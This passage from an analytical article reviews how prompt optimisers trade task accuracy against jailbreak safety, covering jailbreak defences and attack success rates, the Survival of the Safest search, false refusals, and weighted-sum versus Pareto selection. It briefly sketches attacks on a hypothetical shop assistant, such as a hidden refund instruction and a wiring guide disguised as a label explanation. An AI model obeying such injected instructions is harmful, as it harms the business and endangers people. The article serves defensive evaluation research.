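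They trained it on 50 examples from two kinds of jailbreak and tested it on nine kinds of attack, including plain harmful requests. They also used 500 harmless requests that look harmful, such as one from a student who "bombed" a test and wants to apologise to the professor.

| Model | ASR: no defence | ASR: DRO | ASR: DDPO | Harmless answered: no defence | Harmless answered: DRO | Harmless answered: DDPO |
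|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 6.8% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 94.5% | 92.4% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 59.5% | 40.1% | 0.4% | 91.5% | 95.4% | 94.6% |
| Vicuna 13B | 35.4% | 16.2% | 0.7% | 90.9% | 85.4% | 95.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 9.6% | 6.1% | 1.4% | 69.4% | 76.2% | 93.2% |
| OpenChat 7B | 71.2% | 62.9% | 1.0% | 96.5% | 98.0% | 95.6% |

DDPO lowered the ASR on every model and raised the share of harmless requests answered on four of the five. The gain seems to come from tailoring the numbers to each request. When the researchers trained a single fixed list of numbers on the same data and inserted it at the same layer, the ASR was 47.2% on Vicuna and 79.3% on OpenChat. The blanket shift was severe with Robust Prompt Optimization, another fixed defence in the comparison, which cut Vicuna's ASR to 3.0% but left the model answering only 11.8% of the harmless requests.

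The comparison also casts doubt on DRO's apparently free improvement. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3 scored 65.5% without a defence, 47.2% with DRO and 63.5% with DDPO. Zheng and colleagues had measured open-ended answers on other models, so the two findings don't strictly conflict, and researchers often get less out of a rival's method than its inventors do. But a safety prompt that leaves chat quality intact can evidently still damage other abilities. (Goal Prioritization, a written prompt that tells the model to put harmlessness before helpfulness, also costs utility.)

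All nine kinds of attack are older than DDPO, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform against attacks designed to defeat it. DDPO is also not a system prompt, and it needs access to the model's layers while the model is running, which Harbour Lamps doesn't have. It is relevant to prompt writers because the models' hidden states contain enough information to tell most of these requests apart, and fixed prompts use that information poorly.

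### Competition between instructions

A safety instruction can also lower the task score without causing any refusals, because each extra instruction can make the model less reliable at following the others. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write short essays that obeyed 10 to 160 rules at once, covering things like length, opening words and forbidden words. A program checked every rule. Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed all the rules in 94% of essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20, 24% with 40 and none with 80. The other four models were also at or near zero by 80 rules.

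Some of that decline occurs because the chances of obeying each instruction multiply. *SWE-IF* (2025) makes this point, having found a similar collapse on coding tasks with as few as three instructions. But if Sonnet 5 had followed each rule as reliably among 40 as among 10, it would have written a perfect essay about 77% of the time ($0.938^4$), not 24%. It must therefore have followed individual rules less reliably when given more of them, even though the longer lists contained a smaller proportion of hard rules.

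Measuring the share of instructions followed avoids the multiplication. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026) re-scored reports that 24 model configurations had written under instructions to include particular words. Given 500 such instructions, the configurations followed between 7% and 69%. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) tested up to ten instructions and identified conflict between them as an important cause of the decline in instruction-following. At Harbour Lamps, "explain every refusal fully" would conflict with "answer in two sentences", so the model would have to break one of them.

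A single instruction can also sharply reduce accuracy. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes an experiment by Mittal in which a rule about the form of the answer cut one model's accuracy on school arithmetic problems from 93% to 27%. When the task was more demanding, compliance fell most for requirements about the end of the answer and hardly at all for prohibitions. This is mildly reassuring because most safety instructions are prohibitions, though the prohibitions in this experiment concerned the form of the answer. Repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often brought compliance back to between 90% and 100%.

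None of these experiments measures the task score before and after adding a safety instruction to a working system prompt. For a prompt as short as Harbour Lamps', competition between instructions is probably a smaller worry than false refusal, which a single sentence can cause. Competition matters more for long prompts, which an optimiser will produce if it adds a sentence for each failure.

### When a narrower job helps both scores

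Some instructions could make the assistant safer without making it worse at its job. Suppose the shop adds: "Answer only questions about orders, deliveries and returns. For anything else, say that you can help only with these." All 40 test questions are about those subjects, so the task score shouldn't fall, and it may rise if some answers had been going off topic. The instruction also rules out the question about rewiring a lamp to shock somebody, whether or not the model identifies it as harmful. Putting the question into a story about an old electrician's memoirs doesn't help the attacker much, because memoirs are off topic too.

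Limiting a shop's model to the shop's subject plausibly works because harmful requests overlap little with the shop's real work, and topic is often easier to judge than intent. These experiments don't test this. Gupta and Tanwisuth's prompts, for example, set priorities such as refusing or clarifying, but none limits the model to a subject.

The narrow prompt also causes false refusals, such as when a customer asks how to switch off the power before changing a bulb. If the shop permits questions about electrical safety, the model has to judge intent again. The prompt also does little to stop attacks that stay on topic. A hidden instruction to approve a refund and a customer's false report of a damaged parcel to get BRIGHT20 are both about returns.

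## Survival of the Safest: alternating between the two objectives

*Survival of the Safest* (Sinha, Cui and colleagues, 2024), from the software company Intuit, was an early direct attempt to search for prompts that do well on a task and are also safe. All of its test tasks are narrow jobs, such as labelling film reviews as positive or negative, so the results also give some evidence on whether a narrow job improves both scores.

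Their objective is a weighted sum,

$$p^* = \arg\max_p \,[\,w_1 K(p) + w_2 S(p)\,], \qquad w_1 + w_2 = 1$$

where $K(p)$ is the task score of prompt $p$ and $S(p)$ is its safety score, which they call "security". By default both weights are one half. However, the program doesn't rewrite prompts to raise this sum directly. It rewrites them for one score at a time, and uses the weights to decide when to stop rewriting and how to rank the finished prompts.

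### How the search works

The search starts from a short prompt such as "Categorize the sentiment type" and goes through five steps:

1. GPT-3.5 rewords the starting prompt into 50 versions with the same meaning. The program scores them and keeps about 15.
2. The program rewrites the prompts for safety. GPT-3.5 reads a prompt together with the harmful questions that got through, suggests an improvement, and writes a new prompt that follows the suggestion. The program does this for every prompt it has kept, and repeats the step until the best prompt improves by no more than 0.01.
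3. The program rewrites the prompts for the task score in the same way, using wrong answers instead of harmful ones.
4. GPT-3.5 combines pairs of prompts into new prompts that share traits of both (a "crossover").
5. The program ranks the prompts by their weighted sum and reports the best five.

Sinha and colleagues call this "exhaustive" alternation because the program works on each objective until the gains stop. In their pseudocode, the program works on each objective only once, so it switches only once, from safety to the task.

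Under the safety step's instructions to GPT-3.5, a prompt has failed if the model helped with a malicious task. A standard refusal or a request for more information doesn't count as helping. The instructions also include ways to make a prompt secure, such as describing the task in detail and setting strict rules for the input and output format. These suggestions push the search towards narrowing the model's job, and nothing in this step discourages false refusals.

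For a puzzle about coloured objects, optimising for safety alone produced a prompt with the instruction to "treat all objects and colors equally and with respect". The prompt optimised only for task accuracy had a fully worked example and no safety instructions.

After each step the program keeps only "locally optimal" prompts. A prompt $p^*$ is locally optimal for safety if it is at least as safe as every prompt with a similar task score:

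$$S(p^*) \ge S(p) \quad \text{for every } p \text{ with } |K(p) - K(p^*)| < \delta$$

The definition for the task score swaps $K$ and $S$. Sinha and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.00001. During the search, the program tests each prompt on 50 examples, so task scores move in steps of 0.02 and two of them count as "similar" only if they are identical.

This condition is looser than a Pareto front. Of the three Harbour Lamps prompts, A scores 90 on the task and 70 on safety, B scores 84 and 88, and C scores 80 and 85. B beats C on both scores, so C is not on the Pareto front. But no other prompt shares either of C's scores, so C is locally optimal and the program keeps it. A fourth prompt with 84 and 80 would not be locally optimal for safety, because B has the same task score and is safer.

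Scoring one prompt takes 110 model calls, 50 for task examples and 60 for harmful questions, so scoring the 50 starting prompts takes 5,500. Sinha and colleagues estimate the total at about 12,000 calls, which leaves enough to score roughly 60 more prompts. *PhaseEvo* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), by an overlapping team, reports 4,000 calls for an optimiser that targets only accuracy, about a third as many.

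Sinha and colleagues present their method as requiring less computation than searching for a Pareto front, but they don't compare it with any method that searches for one. Finding the front among a few dozen scored prompts takes almost no computation. Most of the computation goes into scoring the prompts, which every method has to do.

### Six tasks, one strong conflict

Three of the six tasks come from *Instruction Induction* (Honovich, Shaham and colleagues, 2022). They are deciding whether a film review is positive, picking the animals out of a list, and extracting the words in a sentence that start with a given letter ("orthography"). The other three are reasoning puzzles from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, which involve working out whom a pronoun refers to, determining the order of five objects, and answering questions about the colours of objects in a row.

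The table shows results for GPT-3.5 with equal weights. For each task, it gives the top-ranked prompt and the prompt with the highest task score among the top five.

| Task | Top-ranked prompt: task | Top-ranked prompt: safety | Most accurate of the top five: task | Most accurate of the top five: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.930 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 1.000 |
| Animals | 0.990 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.993 |
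| Orthography | 0.610 | 0.933 | 0.690 | 0.800 |
| Pronouns | 0.677 | 0.960 | 0.710 | 0.887 |
| Order of objects | 0.560 | 0.987 | 0.580 | 0.907 |
| Colours | 0.903 | 0.980 | 0.927 | 0.927 |

Accuracy and safety barely conflict on the film review and animal tasks, because each has one prompt at or near the top on both scores. On the three puzzles, the more accurate prompts are somewhat less safe, but the differences in accuracy are tiny. For example, the two pronoun prompts differ by about four correct answers.

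Orthography is the exception. When the researchers ranked the prompts by task score alone, the winner scored 0.71 on the task but only 0.44 on safety. The top-ranked prompt in the table scored 0.61 on the task, 10 points lower, but was 49 points higher on safety. Moving from that prompt to the one that scored 0.69 on the task lowers safety by about 13 points, and moving from there to the 0.71 prompt lowers it by another 36. A developer could reasonably choose the 0.69 prompt, but would need a very good reason to choose the 0.71 one.

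The difference in safety is far too big to be chance, since scores of 0.80 and 0.44 mean 120 and 66 safe answers out of 150. The difference in accuracy is less certain. Sinha and colleagues report 50 test examples per task, but a score of 0.93 is impossible with 50. It fits the 100 examples that Honovich and colleagues set aside for each task. With 100 examples, 0.61 and 0.71 differ by ten answers, which could be partly luck.

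Anyone reading the original results by weight should know that the labels appear to be the wrong way round. Sinha and colleagues write that $\alpha$ is the weight on safety and $1-\alpha$ the weight on the task. But their row for $\alpha = 1$ contains the orthography prompt with 0.71 on the task and 0.44 on safety, while the row for $\alpha = 0$ contains the much safer one. The animal prompts follow the same pattern. The numbers make sense only if $\alpha$ is the weight on the task. (Which prompt a given weight selects is a separate calculation.)

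The study has no accuracy-only results for the puzzles, so it doesn't show whether adding the safety objective lowered accuracy. Cui and colleagues tested PhaseEvo on the same puzzles with GPT-3.5, starting once from examples of the task and once from human-written prompts. It averaged 0.70 and 0.68 on pronouns, 0.45 and 0.74 on the order of objects, and 0.58 and 0.77 on colours. The joint search did about as well on pronouns, fell between the two results on the order of objects, and did better on colours. These runs differ in too many ways for a fair comparison, but they don't suggest that adding safety consistently lowers accuracy, and the choice of starting prompt seems to matter more.

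### Prompts that nobody tuned for safety

Sinha and colleagues compared their method on the three simpler tasks with four methods that optimise only for accuracy. APE has a language model generate candidate instructions from examples and keeps the best. Promptbreeder and PhaseEvo evolve new prompts from old ones, and InstructZero searches over lists of numbers that represent instructions.

| Method | Film reviews: task | Film reviews: safety | Animals: task | Animals: safety | Orthography: task | Orthography: safety |
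|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhaseEvo | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| APE | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Promptbreeder | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| InstructZero | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Joint search, equal weights | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.93 |

The prompts tuned only for accuracy have safety scores ranging from 0.30 (very unsafe) to 1.00 (perfectly safe). The comparison doesn't include the untuned prompts, so it can't show whether tuning made any of them less safe. But it does show that accuracy is a poor guide to safety, since four prompts with nearly the same accuracy on film reviews have safety scores between 0.63 and 1.00.

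It also weakens the case for a joint search on the easier tasks. Promptbreeder matches the joint search on film reviews and almost matches it on animals, so a developer could run a few accuracy-only searches, measure the safety of each winner, and pick a good one. This wouldn't have worked on orthography, where the safest accuracy-only prompt has a safety score of only 0.63. The case for the joint search therefore depends mostly on one of the three tasks.

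The task scores in this table probably come from different models. The APE and Promptbreeder scores are identical to those in *Promptbreeder* (2023), which used OpenAI's text-davinci-002 for APE and Google's PaLM 2-L for Promptbreeder. The PhaseEvo scores match those that Cui and colleagues published. Sinha and colleagues seem to have copied the published task scores and measured only the safety scores themselves. If so, a baseline's task and safety scores may come from different models, and small differences in task score between methods mean little.

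The conflict between the two objectives on orthography may also depend on the model. Cui and colleagues report two task scores for PhaseEvo on orthography, 0.72 and 0.94, and the higher one apparently comes from GPT-4. A model that does well on the task might still be accurate enough if a safer prompt lowered its score, although nobody has tested this.

### Does the order of the search matter?

Sinha and colleagues tried two other ways of combining the objectives. In quick alternation, the program rewrites the prompts once for safety, then once for the task, and repeats, whether or not the gains have stopped. In the parallel version, it optimises a separate group of prompts for each objective and then crosses the two groups. The table shows the mean weighted score of all candidate prompts on the animal task.

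| What counts | Exhaustive alternation | Parallel | Quick alternation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.968 | 0.954 | 0.987 |
| Both equally | 0.843 | 0.681 | 0.516 |
| Safety only | 0.785 | 0.407 | 0.046 |

Quick alternation produced candidate prompts that were excellent for picking out animals but led to unsafe answers to about 95% of the harmful questions. Exhaustive alternation produced a far safer pool. Sinha and colleagues suggest that quick alternation leaves too little opportunity to improve on each objective.

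The table's task-only mean of 0.968 for exhaustive alternation looks wrong. The mean score with equal weights should be exactly halfway between the task-only and safety-only means, as it is for the parallel version and for quick alternation. For exhaustive alternation, the halfway point is 0.877, but the reported value is 0.843. The means at the other weights, including 0.873 when the task counts for three quarters, lie on a straight line that reaches about 0.90 when only the task counts. If 0.968 is a mistake for 0.90, exhaustive alternation scored about 8 points lower on the task than quick alternation, not 2. The much safer pool would still justify that loss.

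The means also don't show how uneven the pools are. The safety scores from exhaustive alternation have a variance of 0.146, close to the maximum of about 0.169 for scores between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.785. So the pool probably contains many prompts that score near 1 and a minority that score near 0. A developer uses only one prompt, so the score of the best prompt from each method would be more informative than the mean.

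The order made no difference on film reviews, because the search finished after a single round. The safety-only means were 0.993 for both kinds of alternation and 1.000 for the parallel version. The evidence for exhaustive alternation therefore comes from one task.

The score of 0.046 is strange. According to Li and colleagues, who built the SALAD-Bench questions used here, GPT-3.5 without any special prompt gave safe answers to 88.6% of their plain harmful questions and 73.4% of the ones disguised by attacks. Too little rewriting for safety could explain why quick alternation failed to improve on the starting prompts, but not why a prompt about animals would make the model so much less safe than no prompt. Perhaps the worked examples in such prompts make the model more likely to answer any question. The judge model may also have misclassified the short answers that these prompts produce.

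### What the safety score measured

Sinha and colleagues define security broadly, mentioning prompt injection, jailbreaks and leaks, but they measured only whether the model answered 150 SALAD-Bench questions safely under each prompt. The questions were spread evenly over six kinds of harm, such as misinformation and malicious use. MD-Judge, a judge model trained by Li and colleagues, classified each answer as safe or unsafe.

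This works well for an assistant that writes free text, but it has a loophole for a classifier. Suppose Harbour Lamps uses a prompt that tells a model to sort customers' messages into "positive" and "negative", and somebody asks how to rewire a lamp to shock people. The model answers "negative". MD-Judge should mark this as safe because the answer is harmless, even though the model has not refused and may not have detected that the question was harmful.

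The baselines suggest that this happened often. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022), which introduced APE, lists the best instruction for each task. The one for film reviews tells the model to write "positive" or "negative" and contains no safety wording. If Sinha and colleagues tested this prompt, it got a safety score of 0.96, higher than GPT-3.5 scored without a prompt on either kind of SALAD-Bench question. APE's instruction for the animal task is simply "Pick out the animals from the list", and APE's safety score on that task is perfect.

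The same idea could explain why orthography is so different. The model can do the sentiment and animal tasks on any message, because every message has some sentiment and a message without animals gives an empty list. The orthography task needs a letter in brackets after the sentence. A harmful question doesn't have one, so the model can't do the task and may answer the question instead. All four accuracy-only optimisers had their lowest safety score on orthography, which suggests that the cause is the task more than any one search method. To make the orthography prompt safe, the optimiser has to add instructions for other inputs, and those instructions might interfere with ordinary sentences. This is only a hypothesis, since the study doesn't include the model's answers.

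However, the model doesn't always stick to the task. PhaseEvo's published prompt for the animal task begins "List all the animals from the given inputs", nearly the same instruction as APE's, and adds some examples. Its safety score is 0.48. For film reviews, an accuracy-only prompt in the paper's opening diagram has the same first sentence as PhaseEvo's but a safety score of 0.27, compared with 0.63 for PhaseEvo in the main results. Small differences in wording or formatting evidently strongly affect whether GPT-3.5 treats a harmful question as data to label or as a question to answer.

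Results from other models also fit the loophole. Sinha and colleagues repeated the film review search with two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The top five prompts had an average safety score of 0.997 on Llama and 0.988 on Mistral, compared with 0.997 on GPT-3.5. Average task scores differed much more, at 0.92 for GPT-3.5, 0.88 for Llama and 0.76 for Mistral. In Li and colleagues' tests, two versions of Mistral 7B without a special prompt gave safe answers to only 54% and 80% of the plain questions. The optimised prompts contain safety instructions, which may partly explain the high safety scores. But an instruction to output only a label would be enough for a model to score as safe on this test, however badly it recognises harm.

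An example on the conference poster by Sinha and colleagues supports this reading. The input labelled "malicious" is a request to translate a harmless Russian sentence that means "Love your neighbour as yourself". With the accuracy-only prompt, the model translates it. With the jointly optimised prompt, it replies that the input is beyond the scope of sentiment analysis. The optimised prompt has made the model better at staying on topic, which is useful but different from recognising harmful requests.

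None of this is a problem for a company that wants a sentiment classifier. A classifier that outputs a label for every input can't give anyone instructions for a weapon, and a prompt that reliably keeps it to labels is a real improvement. The results transfer poorly to an assistant like the one at Harbour Lamps, which has to write whole sentences about lamps. They do support the idea that good scores on both objectives are easier to get when the job is narrow, at least when it has a valid output for every input.

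It is also unclear whether the questions were plain or disguised. SALAD-Bench contains both kinds, and Sinha and colleagues describe their sample only by type of harm. The scores don't resolve this because they depend so heavily on the prompt. Without further information, the results are best treated as evidence about harmful questions in general, not about jailbreaks. Even if the sample did include jailbreaks, Li and colleagues wrote them before these prompts existed, so none was an adaptive attack. An attacker who knew about the classifier could, for example, ask it to write its explanation of the label as a wiring guide.

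The judge's errors add further uncertainty. On Li and colleagues' test sets, MD-Judge had an F1 score of 0.82 on plain questions and 0.87 on disguised ones. (F1 combines the share of unsafe answers that a judge catches with the share of answers it flags that are actually unsafe, and 1 is perfect.) It classified 84% of answers from HarmBench correctly. A difference such as 0.993 against 1.000, which is one question in 150, is therefore too small to be meaningful. MD-Judge also scored the prompts both during the search and in the final test, so the search could have exploited its mistakes. *MOAE* (2026), a later study of multi-objective search for agents, also points out this risk.

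Finally, the researchers didn't measure false refusals. A prompt that rejected many film reviews could not score 0.93, but it might still reject other kinds of text. One of the final sentiment prompts tells the model to "only accept inputs that are related to positive and constructive topics" and to answer harmful content with "a neutral message". If Harbour Lamps used this prompt to sort complaints, a customer's complaint that a lamp had caught fire and burned a child might get no label. If the model took "neutral" to be the label, the shop would file the complaint with the messages that need no reply.

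## What a weighted sum can and cannot select

Sinha and colleagues let users set the weight on each score, but a weight such as 0.7 is hard to interpret on its own. It helps to think of it as an exchange rate. Let $w$ be the weight on the task score and $1-w$ the weight on the safety score. If one prompt scores $\Delta t$ higher than another on the task and $\Delta s$ lower on safety, it has the higher weighted sum when

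$$w\,\Delta t > (1-w)\,\Delta s, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \frac{\Delta s}{\Delta t} < \frac{w}{1-w}$$

With equal weights, the right-hand side is 1, so the developer will give up at most one point of safety for each point of task score. With a task weight of 0.8, the limit is four points.

Six of the published prompts for Orthography, the task on which accuracy and safety conflicted most, are on the Pareto front. Four come from the joint search, and the other two come from the accuracy-only optimisers Promptbreeder and PhaseEvo.

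| Prompt | Task | Safety | Task weights at which it wins | Safety points lost per task point gained, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint search, "0.61 prompt" | 0.610 | 0.933 | below 0.52 | – |
| Joint search, "0.64 prompt" | 0.640 | 0.900 | 0.52 to 0.65 | 1.1 |
| Joint search, "0.68 prompt" | 0.680 | 0.827 | 0.65 to 0.73 | 1.8 |
| Joint search, "0.69 prompt" | 0.690 | 0.800 | 0.73 to 0.89 | 2.7 |
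| Promptbreeder | 0.710 | 0.630 | 0.89 to 0.96 | 8.5 |
| PhaseEvo | 0.720 | 0.407 | above 0.96 | 22.3 |

Setting the two sides of the inequality equal gives the switching weight, $w = \Delta s / (\Delta s + \Delta t)$. For example, moving from the 0.61 prompt to the 0.64 prompt gains 0.030 on the task and loses 0.033 on safety, so the switch happens at $w = 0.033/0.063$, or about 0.52.

Equal steps in the weight don't produce equal steps in the result. A developer who tried 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 would get the 0.61 prompt six times out of eleven. The published results agree with this, since the same orthography prompt won with equal weights and when only safety counted. At the other end, raising the weight from 0.88 to 0.90 costs 17 points of safety. (The last two rows are the least reliable, because the task scores for Promptbreeder and PhaseEvo probably come from other models.)

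The last column is easier to use than the weights. Few developers know whether they want a task weight of 0.85 or 0.90, but most could say whether one more correct answer per hundred is worth 8.5 more unsafe answers per hundred harmful questions.

### Prompts that no weight selects

A hypothetical prompt that scores 0.660 on the task and 0.855 on safety would be more accurate than the 0.64 prompt and safer than the 0.68 prompt, and no other prompt would beat it on both scores. But no weighted sum would select it, because it outscores the 0.64 prompt only when the task weight is above 0.69, and the 0.68 prompt only when the task weight is below 0.58.

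A graph shows why. Each prompt is a dot, with the task score increasing to the right and the safety score increasing upwards. For any given weight, all the points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line that slopes down to the right. If that line moves up and to the right without turning, the last dot it touches has the highest weighted sum. Changing the weight changes the line's slope, but the last dot always touches a rubber band stretched around all the dots. The invented prompt sits just inside the band, in a shallow dent between the 0.64 and 0.68 prompts.

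The proof uses the point halfway between those two prompts, (0.660, 0.8635), which has the same task score as the invented prompt and a higher safety score. Its weighted sum is the average of the two prompts' weighted sums, so it can't be higher than the better of the two. If safety has any weight, the invented prompt has a lower weighted sum than the halfway point, and therefore a lower one than at least one of the two prompts. If only the task counts, the 0.68 prompt has a higher weighted sum than the invented prompt. The same argument works for any dot below a line between two others.

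According to a theorem in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), the option with the best weighted sum is always on the Pareto front if every weight is positive, but some points on the front may not win under any weights. Das and Dennis (1997) gave a classic geometrical account of this well-known limitation in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*. *ParetoChat* (2026) calls the points that cannot win "unsupported" and notes that they can occur whenever the options are discrete, as prompts are. In the worst case, the whole front curves inwards, and a weighted sum can find only the two extremes, as the textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) explains. A developer adjusting the weight would then see the choice jump from a very safe prompt to a very accurate one, and might wrongly conclude that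 there was nothing in between.

In this example, the invented prompt comes closest to winning at a task weight of 0.65, where it loses by only 0.003. A developer could get better averages by using the 0.64 prompt for half of all conversations and the 0.68 prompt for the rest. Mixing prompts this way works less well against attackers, who can keep starting new conversations until they get the less safe prompt.

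### Rules that can reach into the dent

A minimum level can select the invented prompt. If the developer requires a safety score of at least 0.85, only the 0.61 prompt, the 0.64 prompt and the invented prompt qualify, and the invented one has the highest task score. A minimum level can select any prompt on the Pareto front if it is set to that prompt's own safety score. Any other prompt that qualifies is then at least as safe, so if it also had a higher task score, the chosen prompt would not be on the front.

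The Chebyshev rule instead compares each prompt with the best available value of each score and picks the prompt whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. Here the best values are 0.720 for the task and 0.933 for safety. With equal weights, the largest shortfall is 0.080 for the 0.64 prompt, 0.106 for the 0.68 prompt and 0.078 for the invented prompt, so the rule picks the invented prompt by a small margin. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) gives an example of three decision rules on the Pareto front where a weighted sum never picks the middle one, but a version of the Chebyshev rule can find all three.

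### The same weight on a different scale

The effect of a weight depends on the scale of the scores. Developers often rescale each score so that the worst candidate gets 0 and the best gets 1, which changes the relative weights of the objectives when their original ranges differ. For the six published prompts, task scores span only 0.11 and safety scores span 0.526, so rescaling stretches the task scores much more. Equal weights on the rescaled scores are equivalent to a task weight of 0.83 on the original ones, which selects the 0.69 prompt instead of the 0.61 prompt.

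Rescaling also makes the result depend on which other prompts are in the pool. Removing Promptbreeder and PhaseEvo, neither of which would have won, narrows the range of safety scores to 0.133. Equal weights on the rescaled scores then select the 0.64 prompt instead of the previous winner.

Even if both scores run from 0 to 1, equal steps need not be equally valuable. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) makes this point about adding up test scores from different fields, such as law and quantitative reasoning. At Harbour Lamps, suppose that 20 of every 10,000 messages are hostile. One more percentage point of task score means about 100 more correct answers, while one more percentage point of safety means 0.2 fewer successful attacks. With equal weights, the shop would treat one successful attack as being as bad as about 500 wrong answers. That could be reasonable for a leaked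 discount code but far too low for instructions that get somebody killed. It is better to choose a weight by estimating these harms than by picking a round number, although the share of hostile messages may rise once attackers discover that a prompt is weak.

### When accuracy pays for a serious failure

A weighted sum always lets a high score on one objective make up for a low score on another. With equal weights, a prompt with perfect accuracy and no jailbreak resistance scores 0.50 and beats a prompt that scores 0.49 on both. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that a similar outcome is possible with any positive weights. The paper recommends first checking which systems meet the safety requirement, then using the weighted sum to rank those that do.

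*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) leaves safety out of its overall score for a similar reason. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would look excellent on average, so the paper treats safety as a hard constraint. (A penalty function, which deducts more points the further a prompt falls below the minimum, is a softer version of the same idea.)

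A minimum level doesn't fully solve the problem if the safety score is an average. The 0.61 prompt led to ten unsafe answers to 150 questions, 25 for each of six kinds of harm. If all ten belonged to one kind, the prompt would fail on 40% of the questions of that kind and still pass a minimum of 0.90. A developer who is especially worried about one kind of harm should set a separate minimum for it.

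A stricter approach is to judge each prompt by its lowest score, so that a high score cannot compensate for a low one. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, Marchenko and Somov (2026) studied this rule for prompts that classify text, using accuracy on different groups of examples instead of accuracy and safety. They found that the lowest score can understate an improvement. One optimised prompt improved the detection of toxic comments in Amharic, initially the worst of six languages, by 6.1 points, but German then became the worst, so the lowest score rose by only 2.4 points. The lowest score is also noisier. On all three of their benchmarks, choosing the best of many prompts by lowest group score produced an apparent gain from luck alone about three times as large as choosing by overall accuracy.

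### How much of the ranking is luck

With equal weights, the 0.61 prompt beats the 0.64 prompt by 0.0015 (0.7715 to 0.7700). Sinha and colleagues report 50 test questions per task, which gives a task score of 0.61 a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of about 0.07. If there were really 100 questions, as the scores suggest, the standard error is about 0.05. One more correct answer for the 0.64 prompt would then raise its weighted sum by 0.005, enough to reverse the ranking.

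Both prompts answered the same questions, so some of the luck cancels out. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the variance of the measured difference between two prompts as

$$\frac{q - \Delta^2}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of questions, $q$ the share of questions on which one prompt succeeds and the other fails, and $\Delta$ the true difference. In the best case, the two orthography prompts differ only on the three task questions and five safety questions that account for the gap between them. Even then, the standard error of the difference in their weighted sums is about 0.011, more than seven times the lead. So the order of these two prompts is noise.

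The switching weights are just as fragile. If the 0.64 prompt had answered one more task question correctly, the first switch would come at a weight of about 0.45. With one fewer correct answer, no weight would select it, and the choice would move from the 0.61 prompt directly to the 0.68 prompt at a weight of about 0.60. The large differences are more reliable, and luck could not plausibly explain why PhaseEvo's prompt is less safe than the 0.61 prompt.

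Luck distorts results more when an optimiser searches through many candidates, because it selects the winner partly for a lucky score. Hu and Tang ran GEPA on a question classification task with only 16 validation questions, which GEPA uses to compare candidates. The score rose by 38.8 points on the validation questions but by only 19.2 on 600 new ones. On a task of sorting bank customers' queries, the apparent gain was 18.8 points and the actual gain was 1.2. With 256 validation questions, the apparent and actual gains differed by at most 3 points.

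Marchenko and Somov check for this without rerunning the model. They repeatedly resample the test questions with replacement and recalculate every prompt's advantage over the starting prompt. They subtract each prompt's originally measured advantage, so that only random variation remains, and record the highest result in each sample. On English comments, the best of 36 prompts improved accuracy on the worst group by 1.9 points, less than the 2.7 points that luck alone would have given the best of 36 on average.

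Minimum levels have the same problem. A prompt whose true safety score is 0.83 has about a one in four chance of scoring at least 0.85 on 150 questions, so a search through many such prompts will probably find one that seems to pass. If the developer required a measured score of 0.90, a prompt whose true score is 0.85 or lower would have about a 5% chance of being accepted, but some good prompts would also be rejected. The developer should also test the final choice on new questions. In Hu and Tang's search loops, scoring the starting and final prompts on 64 unused questions removed the exaggeration on average, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

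A longer test doesn't always make system prompts easier to compare. More questions reduce the noise, but if they are also more varied, they may shrink the difference between prompts. *p1* (2026) points out that a system prompt may help with one question and hurt with another, so the true averages of different prompts become more similar as the questions become more varied.

### Keeping the whole front

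An optimiser can avoid choosing a weight in advance by returning several prompts from the Pareto front. *MO-CAPO* (Büssing, Schlager and colleagues, 2026) argues that users find it hard to set a good weight before they have seen the options. Its optimiser returns a front of prompts that trade accuracy against running cost. Across 12 combinations of model and task, its most accurate prompts were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from those of GEPA and another leading optimiser that returns a single prompt. Keeping the cheaper options therefore seems to have reduced accuracy little, if at all.

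The front can also reveal prompts that do much better on one objective with little or no loss on another. *MOPrompt* (Câmara, Luz and colleagues, 2025) searched for short and accurate prompts for classifying Portuguese film reviews. It found one that matched the 97% accuracy of the best prompt from an accuracy-only search but was 31% shorter. Both searches used the same 100 reviews throughout, so the reported accuracies are probably slightly too high.

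*MAGE* (Singh, 2026) adds three components to GEPA's approach: a memory of earlier prompts, a judge that adjusts over time, and selection from a Pareto front of accuracy, length and safety. After each round, it keeps only the prompts on that front. Singh tested the components separately, using GPT-4o-mini on difficult arithmetic problems.

With Pareto selection alone and three new candidates per round, prompts averaged 39.3% accuracy. With five candidates, they averaged 55.6%, but the standard deviation between runs rose from 4.7 to 17.5 points. Singh suggests that three candidates are too similar for Pareto selection to be useful. Even if three candidates had unrelated scores on three objectives, an average of 2.4 of them would be on the Pareto front, so selection would remove very few.

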